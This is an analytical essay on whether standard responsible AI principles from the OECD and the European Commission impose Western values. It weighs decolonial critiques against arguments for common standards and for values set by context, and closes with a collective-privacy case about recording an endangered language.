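# Do standard responsible AI principles impose one culture's values? The colonisation critique and the case for values set by context

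## How responsible AI came to rest on a short list of principles

Responsible AI refers to the principles, methods and practices that companies, governments and researchers use to try to make building and using artificial intelligence socially and ethically acceptable. Most guidelines share a handful of values: transparency, fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility or accountability, and privacy, often with safety and human oversight. This list now appears in government strategies, company rulebooks and the preamble to a European law. Critics object that using it as a global standard imposes one culture's values on everyone else, and some of them call that colonisation. They would prefer context-specific values, which the community or organisation using an AI system chooses, defines or ranks for itself.

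### A label with no settled meaning

Philosophers were writing about "computer ethics" by the end of the 1970s, and in the 2010s European research policy had a programme of "responsible research and innovation", which asked scientists to involve the public early and to think ahead about social effects. The term "responsible AI" emerged only in 2017, according to *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a history of the field from the University of Edinburgh. It first described work inside AI companies and large consulting firms, which wanted their products to meet public expectations of fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Meta, PwC and Accenture have all written internal documents on responsible AI. Microsoft's six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.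 Meta's five "pillars" are nearly the same.

Tollon and Vallor speculate that these firms chose "responsible" over "ethical" because ethics raises open questions, such as what justice requires, that a company may not want to ask. "Responsible" sounds good and suggests more manageable tasks, such as following the right process, filling in an impact assessment or running a fairness toolkit. The term's vagueness also leaves room for ethics washing, the use of ethical language to look responsible without changing conduct. Academics, policymakers and non-profits soon mixed the label with older ones of their own, and its use spread beyond companies, although several companies and governments have recently backed away from their commitments.

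In *Unravelling Responsible AI*, Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what researchers mean by "responsible AI". They carried out an umbrella review (a review of reviews), searching four academic databases for work from 2013 to May 2024. Of the 555 papers they found, they excluded 406 based on titles and abstracts and another 124 after a closer look. A full reading of the rest left 12, on subjects from dentistry to auditing. Five of the 12 didn't define responsible AI, or responsibility in connection with AI, though all 12 wrote as if readers already knew what it meant. Several used "responsible", "ethical" and "trustworthy" more or less interchangeably.

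These twelve papers used "responsible" in five senses: accountability when something goes wrong, an organisation's commitment to society, a set of principles and practices for developers, sensible behaviour by users, and the motives that lead people to follow the rules. The sample is small and the search covered only work in English, so the findings don't cover how people discuss the matter in other languages. But Reyes-Cruz and colleagues also cite a larger earlier study with a similar result, in which only five of 254 papers specifically addressed the definition.

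Responsible AI has no agreed definition, so people tend to define it by a list of principles. One of the 12 reviews, for example, uses it as an umbrella term for transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, and privacy. An argument about whose values responsible AI reflects therefore soon becomes an argument about the list.

### Two official lists

Two documents from the spring of 2019 show which principles are on the short list. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the Commission appointed, set out seven requirements. Six weeks later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which now has 38 mostly wealthy member states, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It contains five principles, which the table gives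 as revised in May 2024. Neither document is legally binding.

| Theme | European Commission expert group: seven requirements | OECD: five principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Part of "rule of law, human rights and democratic values" |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Part of "rule of law, human rights and democratic values" |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of "rule of law, human rights and democratic values" |
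| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety |
| Openness | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Wider benefit | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
| Answerability | Accountability | Accountability |

Every European requirement has a counterpart in the OECD text, though three of them share the same one. The details are also similar. Under both documents, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and have some recourse if a system harms them. The documents differ mostly in emphasis. The OECD text begins with growth and includes democratic values in a principle, while the European Commission guidelines call for developers to consider future generations and other living beings.

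Official lists from other parts of the world look similar. The *Appendix* of international principles from Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission summarises more than a dozen, including lists from Japan, Brazil, South Korea, Singapore and South Africa. Transparency appears in every summary except that of a 2023 United States executive order. Some lists also have local additions. Japan's includes fair competition and education, South Korea's includes solidarity, and a Brazilian bill calls for full reparation for damage.

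### Why people wanted one list

By 2019 there were dozens of such documents, a problem that Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, called "principle proliferation". If the lists agreed, the extra ones were redundant, and if they disagreed, people would not know which to follow. Floridi and Cowls most feared a "market for principles", in which a company could shop for the set that suited it. Floridi calls this ethics shopping, which means picking principles after the fact to justify what one was already doing. In theory, a common list makes that harder.

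A common list also gives people a standard for comparison. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, described the shared principles as a benchmark for communicating expectations and judging what a project delivers. They thought people would find it harder to design AI together without one. Governments have a similar interest. The OECD presents its principles as a foundation for rules that work together across jurisdictions, and in its recommendation it asks governments to develop global technical standards and internationally comparable indicators.

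Law and auditing also favour a short list, because regulators have to write down requirements and auditors have to know beforehand what to look for. Floridi and Cowls worried that having to sort through a growing number of declarations would delay laws, standards and best practices. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act later restated the expert group's seven principles. The passage, *Recital 27*, describes them as non-binding and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct.

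These are ordinary administrative reasons, and none depends on a belief that European or American values are best. But they favour whichever list is already in circulation when someone needs one.

### Summarising, adopting and scoring

Critics and defenders of the standard list often fail to distinguish between summarising many documents into a few themes, adopting one set of themes as the reference, and turning that reference into a test.

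Floridi and Cowls compared the 47 principles in six prominent documents with the four principles commonly used in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. All 47 fitted once they added a fifth, explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. Floridi and Cowls acknowledged that all six documents came from initiatives with global scope or from Western liberal democracies, and they called for a wider range of perspectives.

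The choice of headings accounts for some of the agreement that such comparisons find. Morley and colleagues compared a set of principles from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with Western ones and found a remarkable similarity. But they sorted the Chinese text under the same five headings, and had to enter one Beijing principle, "Be Ethical", under both justice and explicability. They called the consensus fragile because the documents use slightly different terms, which may not have the same meaning. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of guidelines from many countries, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) likewise found that the guidelines converge on the five core principles but differ substantially over what they mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out.

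Dotan (2021), in *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles*, compared five overviews of such principles and found five different sets of themes, of five to eleven items each, because each team had chosen its own documents and method. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, raised a related worry about using medical ethics as a template. Doctors have common aims, duties to their patients, a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and strong legal accountability. AI developers lack all of these, so agreement on a list of principles may hide deep political and moral disagreement.

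Adopting a list of principles differs from summarising existing ones, because adoption gives the list authority over people who had no part in writing it. The OECD invites non-member states to adhere to its recommendation, and within weeks the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from it. The OECD now counts 47 adherents. Brazil, which is not a member, adhered at the start, and the summary of its national AI strategy in the Victorian Law Reform Commission compilation reads almost exactly like the OECD's headings. Dotan also distinguishes adoption from summarising. She argues that even if researchers found a single core set, applying it universally could subject whole populations to principles that a small elite had formulated. No state had to sign up, so it is open to question whether adoption under these conditions amounts to imposition.

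Scoring AI systems against such principles goes a step further. In July 2020, after a trial in the second half of 2019, the European Commission expert group released a self-assessment checklist for developers based on its seven requirements. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, has eleven headings. A checklist that a company fills in for itself is still fairly loose. A machine learning benchmark, which is a scored test that ranks systems against one another, needs a much more exact definition of what counts as good.

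A principle such as justice can lose some of its meaning when it is turned into a test. In the documents that Floridi and Cowls compared, justice covers the elimination of discrimination, shared prosperity, and the defence of solidarity, including mutual assistance such as social insurance. A summary can group all of these under one heading, but a test that compares a system's error rates for different groups measures only an aspect of discrimination. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system's decisions are morally correct. They prefer to speak of "values" rather than "ethics" because values always belong to someone, so researchers who use the word have to say whose values they mean.

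Evidence that a summary drew mainly on Western documents does not establish that anyone had to follow it. Defenders who point out that "fairness" is broad enough for every culture still need to address any test that gives the word a single meaning.

### Four terms and one question

The dispute uses some terms from philosophy and social theory, which a single case can illustrate. Suppose a clinic uses AI to read scans, and one scan shows signs of a serious illness. The software sends the result only to the patient, to protect the patient's privacy, but families in this community expect to hear such news together.

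Ethical universalism is the view that some moral principles hold for everyone, whatever their culture. A universalist might say that patients everywhere have a right to decide who knows about their illness, though universalists can disagree about which principles are universal. Ethical relativism is the view that moral principles are valid only relative to a culture or group. On this view, if a community's morality puts the family first, telling the family about a patient's illness is right there, and an outsider has no neutral standpoint from which to call it wrong.

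Ethical pluralism is the view that cultures can share some values while legitimately interpreting, ranking and applying them differently. A pluralist could say that everyone involved wants to protect the patient from harmful exposure, but that communities may differ over whether telling the patient's brother counts as exposure. The pluralist still has to explain which differences are legitimate.

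Coloniality means patterns of power and knowledge that began under colonial rule and have outlasted it. The term would fit the clinic if the software came from the former ruling power, a foreign funder insisted on its privacy settings, and inspectors recorded the family custom as a fault without asking why people keep it. A charge of coloniality concerns who sets the rules, while the other three views concern what makes a principle valid, so someone can believe in universal principles and still object to how this list reached the clinic.

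The question is whether governments, companies and auditors impose one culture's values on people who do not share them when they make the standard list their common reference. The answer depends on what people in different places mean by these values, how they rank them, and what happens when the principles are applied in a clinic, office or village. It also depends on whether anyone there has the power to change the principles. Knowing who first wrote a value into a guideline is not enough, because people in Nairobi may want privacy as much as people in Brussels do. Agreement on the words is not enough either, because people may understand them differently.

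## The argument that standard principles are a form of colonisation

Critics rarely set out the colonisation critique step by step, but doing so makes it easier to see what they would have to show. Pieced together from several authors, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A few institutions, most of them in Europe and North America, wrote the documents behind the standard list.
2. The list carries the moral tradition of the people who wrote it.
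3. It spreads through the power of its authors, without the free agreement of everyone else.
4. Where it arrives, it pushes other moral traditions aside.
5. Powerful outsiders who replace a people's values with their own repeat a colonial pattern.
6. So making the standard list the world's yardstick repeats a colonial pattern.

*Escaping the Western Cosm-Ethical Hegemony* (Goffi, 2021) comes closest to defending every step of the argument. *Decolonizing the 'Ethics of AI'* (Piedra, 2023) concentrates on the claims that the standard principles carry a Western moral tradition and hide others. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) focuses on the claim about power, especially which countries and companies get to set norms for the rest. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (Gwagwa and Mollema, 2024) argues that exported AI rules and systems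 crowd out other ways of thinking, but stops short of calling this colonialism outright.

The most recent statement of the critique is *Whose responsibility?* (Eke, Nkwo and colleagues, October 2026), a review of 63 works by African scholars and practitioners, including blogs and reports as well as academic papers. They argue that the seemingly neutral standard of responsible AI is one regional tradition that has become a global norm. They use the term "coloniality" and reserve "colonisation" for direct rule by an empire. Following the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, they distinguish control over economies and politics, the treatment of European rationality as the only standard of truth, and the ranking of colonised peoples as less than fully modern. They discuss the standard list of principles mainly as an example of the second. Their review covers what critics have written, so it doesn't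 show how common these views are among Africans generally.

### Goffi and "cosm-ethics"

The French philosopher of AI Emmanuel Goffi warned in a January 2021 essay, published in English by Beyond the Horizon, that AI could become an instrument of "modern imperialism". He complained that his side condemns Chinese and American imperialism while building its own "ethical empire".

His longer paper, which followed that July, starts from the premise that states are racing for dominance in AI and use rules as a weapon. Goffi counts guidelines, finds that most come from the West, and adds that their methods are Western too. The guidelines draw on virtue ethics (what a good person would do), deontology (what duty requires) or consequentialism (what has the best results). He thinks a thin version of deontology dominates because a set of duties is easy to hand down from above.

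Goffi calls the result "cosm-ethics", a blend of "cosmetics" and "ethics". It means using the vocabulary of ethics to build trust and promote one's interests without doing any ethical thinking. This is close to ethics washing, but Goffi adds that once a product carries the label "ethical", people stop asking the questions that might have led them to different standards, including standards from other cultures.

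Goffi then turns to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher of duty, to argue that the guidelines fail even on Western terms. In Kant's ethics, a person tests a rule by asking whether everyone could adopt it, and then follows it because it is right. Goffi calls this bottom-up because it begins with an individual's own will, whereas officials and companies write AI guidelines and everyone else conforms. Kant held that an act that merely conforms to duty has no moral worth, so Goffi concludes that following AI guidelines doesn't make anyone's conduct, or any AI system, ethically acceptable.

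I think Kant's text supports much less than this. His own example is a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the normal price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper's action has no moral worth, but the customers still pay a fair price. Similarly, a bank that removes a discriminatory rule from its lending software only because it fears a fine still treats its applicants better than before. Goffi's argument would also count against a village council's code if people followed it simply because it exists. Kant's ethics also fits poorly with a critique of universalism, since he thought the moral law binds every rational being.

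Goffi's main target is the European Union, which he calls a "moral crusader". He argues that the EU can't match American or Chinese technology, so it uses rules to shape the market and keep competitors out. He cites the EU's 2018 AI strategy, which raised concerns about competitiveness and the take-up of AI across the economy. The expert group's 2019 guidelines then made trustworthiness a condition for people to develop and use AI, and a 2020 White Paper again tied trust to competitiveness. Goffi accepts that Europe wants to profit from AI, but he objects to these documents presenting trust as a moral duty when he thinks it is a means to economic success.

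He expects this to backfire because companies might move to places with looser rules, consumers would lose track of which norms to trust, and China, India and other rising powers would resist.

The documents do show a commercial motive, but governments often have mixed motives for worthwhile rules. The documents don't show that Europe imposes its values on other countries. A Kenyan company that wants to sell software in Europe has to follow European law, much as a carmaker has to meet European brake standards. Goffi doesn't trace how European rules came to govern what Kenyans do at home, which he would need to do to show that Europe imposes its values on Kenya.

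Goffi's claim that universal values don't exist is weaker still. He argues that if they did, nobody would need to struggle over global regulation. But people who share a value can still fight over what it requires and who should enforce it. He also cites Jobin and colleagues, who found that no single principle appeared in every guideline they studied. That finding only covers what the documents contain, and an organisation can leave privacy out of a guideline without thinking that privacy is worthless. Goffi also bases his own demand for respect for cultural diversity partly on a universalist document, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

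### Metzinger's complaint about "Trustworthy AI"

Goffi relies heavily on Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the European expert group and criticised its work as soon as it came out in 2019. Extracts from his article appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*. Metzinger called "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that reliable AI would make an untrustworthy government more effective at behaving badly. He wrote that the real purpose of the phrase was to develop future markets, and that ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy.

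This fits Goffi's description of cosm-ethics very well, but Metzinger was criticising industry's influence, not complaining that the guidelines were too European. In the same article he called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, ruled out China as a source for serious ethical discussion, and said that Europe had a historical responsibility to lead. According to Times Higher Education, he told a meeting of university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay regulation.

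Goffi also writes that Metzinger left the expert group because of this use of ethics. That seems to be wrong. When Metzinger and Coeckelbergh attacked the European Commission's White Paper in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* in 2020, the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* still described both philosophers as members of the group. They complained that the Commission had stripped out most of the ethics and ignored the group's proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics. They concluded that the few ethicists among the group's 52 members had been a fig leaf.

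Metzinger, a member of the group, supports Goffi on one point, the commercial motive. He told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that Europe had already lost the technology race to the United States and China in some areas, and that the idea was to make ethically trustworthy technology its selling point. He also said in the same answer that the basic European idea is exactly right.

### Principles inherited from American medicine

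Goffi infers that the list is Western largely from who wrote it, whereas Piedra looks at what it contains. Piedra focuses on principlism, the practice of applying a few general principles to moral problems. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made it famous in medical ethics with the four principles that Floridi and Cowls later used to sort AI guidelines. Critics called these the "Georgetown mantra" because people recited them instead of working through ethical theories. Piedra cites the bioethicist Søren Holm, who argued that the four principles reflect the common morality of one country, the United States. Piedra argues that AI ethics adopted both the method and its liberal picture of the person as an individual whose rights and interests come before social ties.

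He cites *AI4People*, a 2018 synthesis by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, for the link to medicine. Some AI guidelines do derive from medical ethics. The European expert group, for example, drew its seven requirements from four principles that closely resemble the medical ones. But *AI4People* sorted existing lists, such as the Asilomar principles and the Montreal Declaration, and a guideline can fit under medical headings without deriving from American bioethics.

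Piedra's best evidence is a worked alternative, Sumak Kawsay or "good living". In this Indigenous ethic from Ecuador and Bolivia, the community comes before the individual and human beings are one element of Pachamama, Mother Earth. Autonomy depends on a people's tie to its territory, so the idea of an isolated, rational individual choosing freely makes little sense. Privacy is collective too, and nature has rights of its own. AI guidelines, by contrast, usually call for "human-centric" technology, an approach that Piedra thinks treats nature as a store of raw materials.

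The difference could matter in practice. Suppose a company asks each person in a village for permission to use their medical records. This may satisfy an ordinary privacy rule. But if the records together reveal something about the whole village, then on Piedra's account the village as a group also has a claim, and the company has not asked for its permission.

Sumak Kawsay is a serious moral view in which autonomy and privacy mean something different. Piedra has no data on how many people in the Andes hold it, or on whether they would object to a rule that also protected individuals. He calls his approach exploratory and asks for more studies, for example in Latin American countries. His only statistic for Western control of knowledge is that 86% of papers at AI conferences in 2018 had authors from the United States and Canada, Europe or East Asia. This is weak evidence because it covers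 AI research rather than ethics, and because it includes China and Japan.

### Complaints about data, labour and ownership

Much of the writing that people cite for the colonisation critique says little about principles. Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at DeepMind, describe five "sites" where they see colonial patterns in AI:

- decision systems that repeat old discrimination
- low-paid "ghost workers" who label data
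- companies that test products on people with little legal protection
- rules for AI that rich countries write
- development projects that treat poor communities paternalistically

Only the site about rules concerns the standard principles. The worry there is that the OECD's principles will give a lasting advantage to the countries that moved first, and that governments will copy guidelines that don't suit their needs or resources.

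One of their examples supports the case for common standards. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain. Mohamed and colleagues call this "ethics dumping", the export of practices that would be unacceptable at home. Nigerians and Kenyans had too little privacy protection, and an enforceable common standard might have helped them. Mohamed and colleagues also offer decolonial theory as a way to bring AI research closer to established ethical principles, not as a reason to abandon them.

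Abeba Birhane popularised the phrase "algorithmic colonisation". Her paper *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) begins with Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was mapping the population of most of Africa. She argues that the company thereby gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about Africans. She also describes Branch and Tala, two lending apps prominent in Kenya and run from California, and Safaricom, a Kenyan company 40% owned by the British firm Vodafone. Safaricom made a profit of $620 million in 2019, which went to shareholders as dividends. She adds that Nigeria imports 90% of its software, so local firms mostly produce add-ons.

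Birhane says she is rejecting a business model, not AI or even Western AI as such. In one passage, she writes that insisting on a single ethical framework for every culture is unattainable and imposes a single worldview. But she ends by asking for guidelines and safeguards that protect individual rights, freedom and privacy, which are standard items in responsible AI principles. She wants to change who decides what they require, since she ties the meaning of "ethical" and "responsible" to local contexts and experts.

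Others who call AI colonial say even less about the list of principles. In Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), the scholar Sabelo Mhlambi talks about monopolies, dependence on foreign infrastructure, and investors who decide which problems AI will solve. In *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential*, Zimeta (2023) notes that 86% of genomic research uses the genes of people with white European ancestry, who are about 12% of the world's population, and that workers in low-income countries label harmful content for as little as $10 a day. She regrets that the digital economy has no equivalent of the environmental and social reporting that companies in other sectors produce, so she is in effect asking for another common standard.

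Goffi, Piedra, and Eke and colleagues object to the list of principles itself, while Birhane, Mhlambi, Zimeta and most of *Decolonial AI* object to who owns the data and the companies and who gets the money. Fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other. A Californian lender could rewrite its fairness policy around Ubuntu, the southern African ethic that defines people through their relationships, and still send its profits back to California, while a Kenyan-owned lender could adopt the OECD's principles word for word.

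The critics also disagree about which Western tradition the list reflects. Goffi sees a watered-down version of Kant's ethics that hides a concern for results. Birhane calls many of the principles "firmly utilitarian", meaning that they aim at the best outcome for the greatest number. Piedra blames American pragmatism and utilitarianism. He also counts Kant's idea of autonomy among the Western assumptions, whereas Goffi uses that idea to criticise the guidelines. Words as broad as "fairness" can probably fit all of these theories. The critics agree on a narrower claim, that the list begins with the individual and leaves too little room for communities.

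Both kinds of complaint came up at a workshop that the research programme Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) held at the University of Nottingham on 9 May 2024. *Decolonising AI*, by Eke and Reyes Cruz, reports that the philosopher Patrice Haynes gave the opening lecture. She defined decolonisation as reclaiming identity, agency and sovereignty, and gave examples of people who wanted to widen the range of views rather than remove the European ones. Two groups then discussed what decolonising AI means, why it matters and how to do it. They talked about the dismissal of non-Western values, and also about exploited workers and who owns data and algorithms from the Global South.

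Their practical suggestions included a toolkit and a way of assessing whether AI meets "decoloniality requirements", which sounds a lot like another checklist. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues also mention scholars who want to add solidarity and decoloniality to the principles of ethical AI. This would extend the standard list but wouldn't answer Piedra's doubt that *any* series of principles can guarantee ethical AI.

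### Does it matter where a principle came from?

Even if Europeans and North Americans did write the whole list, a privacy rule could still be a good rule for Ecuador. Rejecting an idea because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Some of the critics accept this point. Gwagwa and Mollema say that Western values are "not wrong per se".

The origin of the principles can still matter in other ways. A narrow group is likely to miss problems it has never had. It may also lack the authority to set principles for others, just as a neighbour who lets himself into your house and tidies it had no right to do so, even if he leaves it better than he found it. So the objection works against anyone who concludes that the principles are false, but not against people who complain that they had no say.

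Eke and colleagues claim more generally that all knowledge comes from some historical and cultural position and that no ethical vocabulary is free of context. If that is true, it applies to Ubuntu and decolonial theory as much as to the OECD principles, so it is no reason to prefer one of them over the others. Eke and colleagues seem to accept this, since they don't want a new centre for responsible AI, African or otherwise.

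### Governments that chose the list

Some non-Western governments, including Brazil's, have taken up such principles themselves. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, now has its own set. It promises both an approach based on human rights and respect for different national contexts (DCO, 2025).

Governments can also refuse to sign international declarations. Mohamed and colleagues recall that India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, at the G20 summit in 2019 because it didn't reflect their interests. They treat this as evidence of exclusion. But the G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's at the same summit. If these three governments could reject the declaration and accept the AI principles, power alone doesn't explain why the principles spread.

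Critics reply that a government's consent isn't the same as its people's consent, and especially not the consent of a minority the government has never listened to. In the DCO's case, the organisation's secretariat developed the principles. Critics also reply that a choice can be formally free but badly constrained. Gwagwa and Mollema borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which someone can dominate you by arbitrarily restricting your options, even if you never notice. They add that this can happen by accident, when the alternatives become too expensive to use. For example, a country might be free to write its own AI rules but find that every funder and auditor works from the OECD's headings.

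That is plausible, but the same thing happens with any successful standard, even an uncontroversial one. To show domination, critics would need cases in which a government wanted different principles and gave them up because of the cost. Gwagwa and Mollema also describe three competing exporters of digital rules: the European Union, whose approach centres on rights, the United States, whose approach is driven by markets, and China, whose approach is built on social control. Because these approaches differ, a country under pressure from all three isn't being pushed to adopt a single list.

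The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò takes the point about choice much further in *Against Decolonisation* (2022), a book about African thought and politics rather than AI. He accepts the word "decolonisation" for the ending of colonial rule but objects to applying it to every idea or institution with a European past. Africans have taken up modern political ideas, debated them and made them their own. He argues that treating those ideas as only foreign impositions denies Africans their agency. On this view, a Ghanaian official who wants companies to explain their algorithms may simply have good reasons.

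This counts most against critics who treat the list as alien to everyone outside the West. It hardly applies to Birhane, who complains that African agency has too little room. Mohamed and colleagues make a similar point to Táíwò's when they write that colonialism was "never only an act of imposition", and they warn against dividing the world into "the West and the rest". But it would be just as careless to assume that officials always choose freely, so someone has to find out what options they had.

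### What the word "colonisation" should cover

In "Decolonization is not a metaphor" (2012), Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that decolonisation means giving land and life back to Indigenous peoples. They say that using the word for reforming schools or changing how people think lets settlers feel innocent while they keep the land. The same objection would apply to calling a more inclusive AI guideline decolonisation.

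Gwagwa and Mollema call the comparison with colonialism a metaphor that brings out real similarities, and they decline to argue that exporting laws is colonialism in the full sense. Colonial powers imposed their culture through violence and direct rule, whereas no one uses military force to enforce the OECD's principles.

Eke and colleagues avoid the historical mistake by switching to "coloniality", a word that never implied direct rule. I doubt the switch would satisfy Tuck and Yang, who want to know what the people who lost land will get back. It also doesn't satisfy Táíwò, who objects to extending the idea from government to knowledge.

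### Can a company be colonised?

People who want context-specific values often mean an organisation's values as well as a culture's. This raises the question of whether imposing outside standards could wrong a company in the same way as a colonised people. *The fragmentation of responsible AI*, a study of the AI policies that organisations publish, treats responsible AI as many separate practices that vary by sector. A newspaper and a bank may mean different things by the term, and an outside standard could override both meanings.

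But a company isn't much like a people. Its managers can quickly rewrite its values, its staff can resign and its owners can sell. A people usually has a shared history, often a language and a homeland, and its members can't leave it the way employees leave a job. A company that has to follow someone else's privacy rule may have a fair complaint about cost or poor fit, but it hasn't lost the kind of right to self-government that peoples have. Most of this literature describes companies as the colonisers. And a business that calls regulation an attack on its culture may just want to avoid the regulation.

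The charge of colonisation makes more sense when the organisation represents a people. If an Indigenous nation runs its own health service, overriding the service's values may override the nation's. Staff in Nairobi who have to apply a rulebook from California might also have a case, but the wrong is to them and the people they serve, whether or not the firm is wronged too.

When an interviewer asked Mhlambi whether even privileged residents of Silicon Valley are being colonised, he said that the pattern doesn't stop at marginalised communities. He cited the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, who sees colonial injustice as the prototype of future oppression everywhere. That may be true, but if "colonised" describes an engineer in Palo Alto as well as a farmer in Ethiopia, we can no longer use it to describe what is special about the farmer's position.

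### Which steps evidence can settle

Who wrote the guidelines and how their principles spread are both factual questions. The first can be answered by counting the writers, but the second is harder because researchers must find out what governments and organisations wanted, what they gave up, and what they would have lost by refusing. The claim that the principles push other traditions aside needs evidence from the places they reach. People there might drop their own way of handling a problem, keep it alongside the new rule, or ignore the rule altogether.

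Whether the list carries one culture's moral tradition is only partly an empirical question. Surveys can show whether people elsewhere hold the same values and what they mean by them, but deciding whether a principle belongs to Kant, to American medicine or to no particular tradition also takes interpretation.

Whether replacing a people's values repeats a colonial pattern depends on what "colonial" means and what makes imposition wrong, and no survey can settle that. Táíwò could agree with Eke and colleagues on every fact about how the OECD's principles reached Africa and still disagree with them about whether to call it colonial.

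## The case for values set by context, and the charge of relativism

Even if the critics are right that the standard list reached much of the world unfairly, it doesn't follow that every place should have its own values, because a country could reopen the discussion and choose the same list. People who want context-specific values therefore need separate arguments. They have at least five, none of which depends on the others.

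### Five arguments for local values

One argument is that the same word means different things in different places. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica and France, and asked them to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy. Participants tended to connect fairness with access. One said that "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". They treated transparency more as a way to build trust and question decisions than as technical disclosure. One described farmers who asked how an AI tool predicted rain. Nobody could tell them, and they became uncomfortable about sharing their data.

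Participants were asked to define each value "based on your cultural context", which invites people to look for differences. Some of their answers may not be specific to a culture, since a farmer in Ohio might also want to know how an app predicts rain. Seven of the ten countries had a single participant, so the interviews can't show how common any of these meanings are. They do show that well-informed people use the words in ways that a standard test could miss. But this supports only the claim that shared values need local definitions, not the stronger claim that cultures hold different values.

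The list may also leave out things people care about. The same experts named respect, community and collective well-being. Aggarwal (2020), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Intercultural Digital Ethics*, describes papers that start from Ubuntu, Islamic thought, and the idea of harmony in China and Japan. Defenders of common principles reply that broad principles already cover such values. Scholars in Hong Kong once objected that filial piety, the duties of children to their parents, sets Confucian ethics apart from Western ethics. Beauchamp and Childress answered that filial piety falls well within their four principles. Jecker (2025), who recounted the exchange in a keynote lecture, remarked that this answer seems to make the four principles the final arbiter. In practice, even if filial piety can be classed under "beneficence", an auditor whose checklist doesn't mention parents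 has little reason to ask about them.

Another argument is that people who have to follow rules should help write them. Gwagwa and Mollema want regional perspectives to shape global AI rules, and they think the United Nations could host this work if it takes account of the harm AI has done in the global South. The same reasoning applies within a community, so village elders shouldn't write rules for the village's young women without asking them.

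Local rules may also fit local harms better. An American fairness test might compare a lending system's errors by race and sex. In a district where lenders discriminate by caste or clan, the system could pass this test and still reject the same families that lenders rejected before. Oguine and colleagues interviewed one expert who complained that content moderators apply foreign standards of nudity, and another who complained that AI systems make no allowance for women who cover their faces. Still, a universalist can accept all this, because applying the same values in different places can require different rules.

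Finally, variety might help societies learn from one another. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw ethics as a never-ending experiment. AI is new and nobody knows the best way to deal with it, so it helps to have many ideas to try. But countries can learn from each other's experiments only if they roughly agree on what counts as a better result. If Kenya and Peru regulate lending apps differently, and one cares only about debt while the other cares only about growth, neither will learn much from the comparison. So anyone who makes this argument can't also hold that values are valid only within a culture.

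### When every speaker agrees and the community objects

Designers' assumptions about privacy can conflict with a community's own rules. Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, recalls a 1998 study of technology designers and three Aboriginal peoples in Australia, the Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima. The designers assumed that communication should be open and that everyone should have equal access. But in these communities only certain people may hold some kinds of knowledge, and people must not speak the names of the dead.

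In a hypothetical case, a company wants to build software that understands and speaks a language with 3,000 speakers. It pays 200 adults to record conversations and stories. Each hears a clear explanation in their own language, knows that the company will sell the product, and signs freely. The community's council then objects because some of the stories belong to particular families, a few recordings name people who died recently, and anyone who buys the software will be able to produce speech that sounds as if it came from the community.

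Individual privacy requires the company to get free and informed consent, keep the recordings safe, use them only for the purpose it described, and let speakers withdraw. It also protects people the speakers mention, so if a story reveals a living neighbour's illness, the company has to cut that part or ask the neighbour's permission. Once the company has done all this, it may go ahead. The council can try to persuade speakers to withdraw, but it has no veto.

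Under collective privacy, the company also needs the community's agreement, because the other 2,800 speakers signed nothing and the recordings together reveal things that no single speaker has the right to give away, such as the stories and the way the community talks. The council may refuse or set conditions. It might ask the company to leave out the restricted stories, delete the names of the dead, and ask permission again before selling the recordings to anyone else.

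This requirement could mean that the company needs agreement from both the speaker and the community, so either can stop it, or that the community's agreement replaces the speaker's. Under the second version, the council could hand over recordings of a woman who refused. UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics, which Jecker also quotes, allows researchers to seek a community's agreement in addition to individual consent, but never as a substitute for it. The declaration wasn't written for speech software, but the same distinction applies here.

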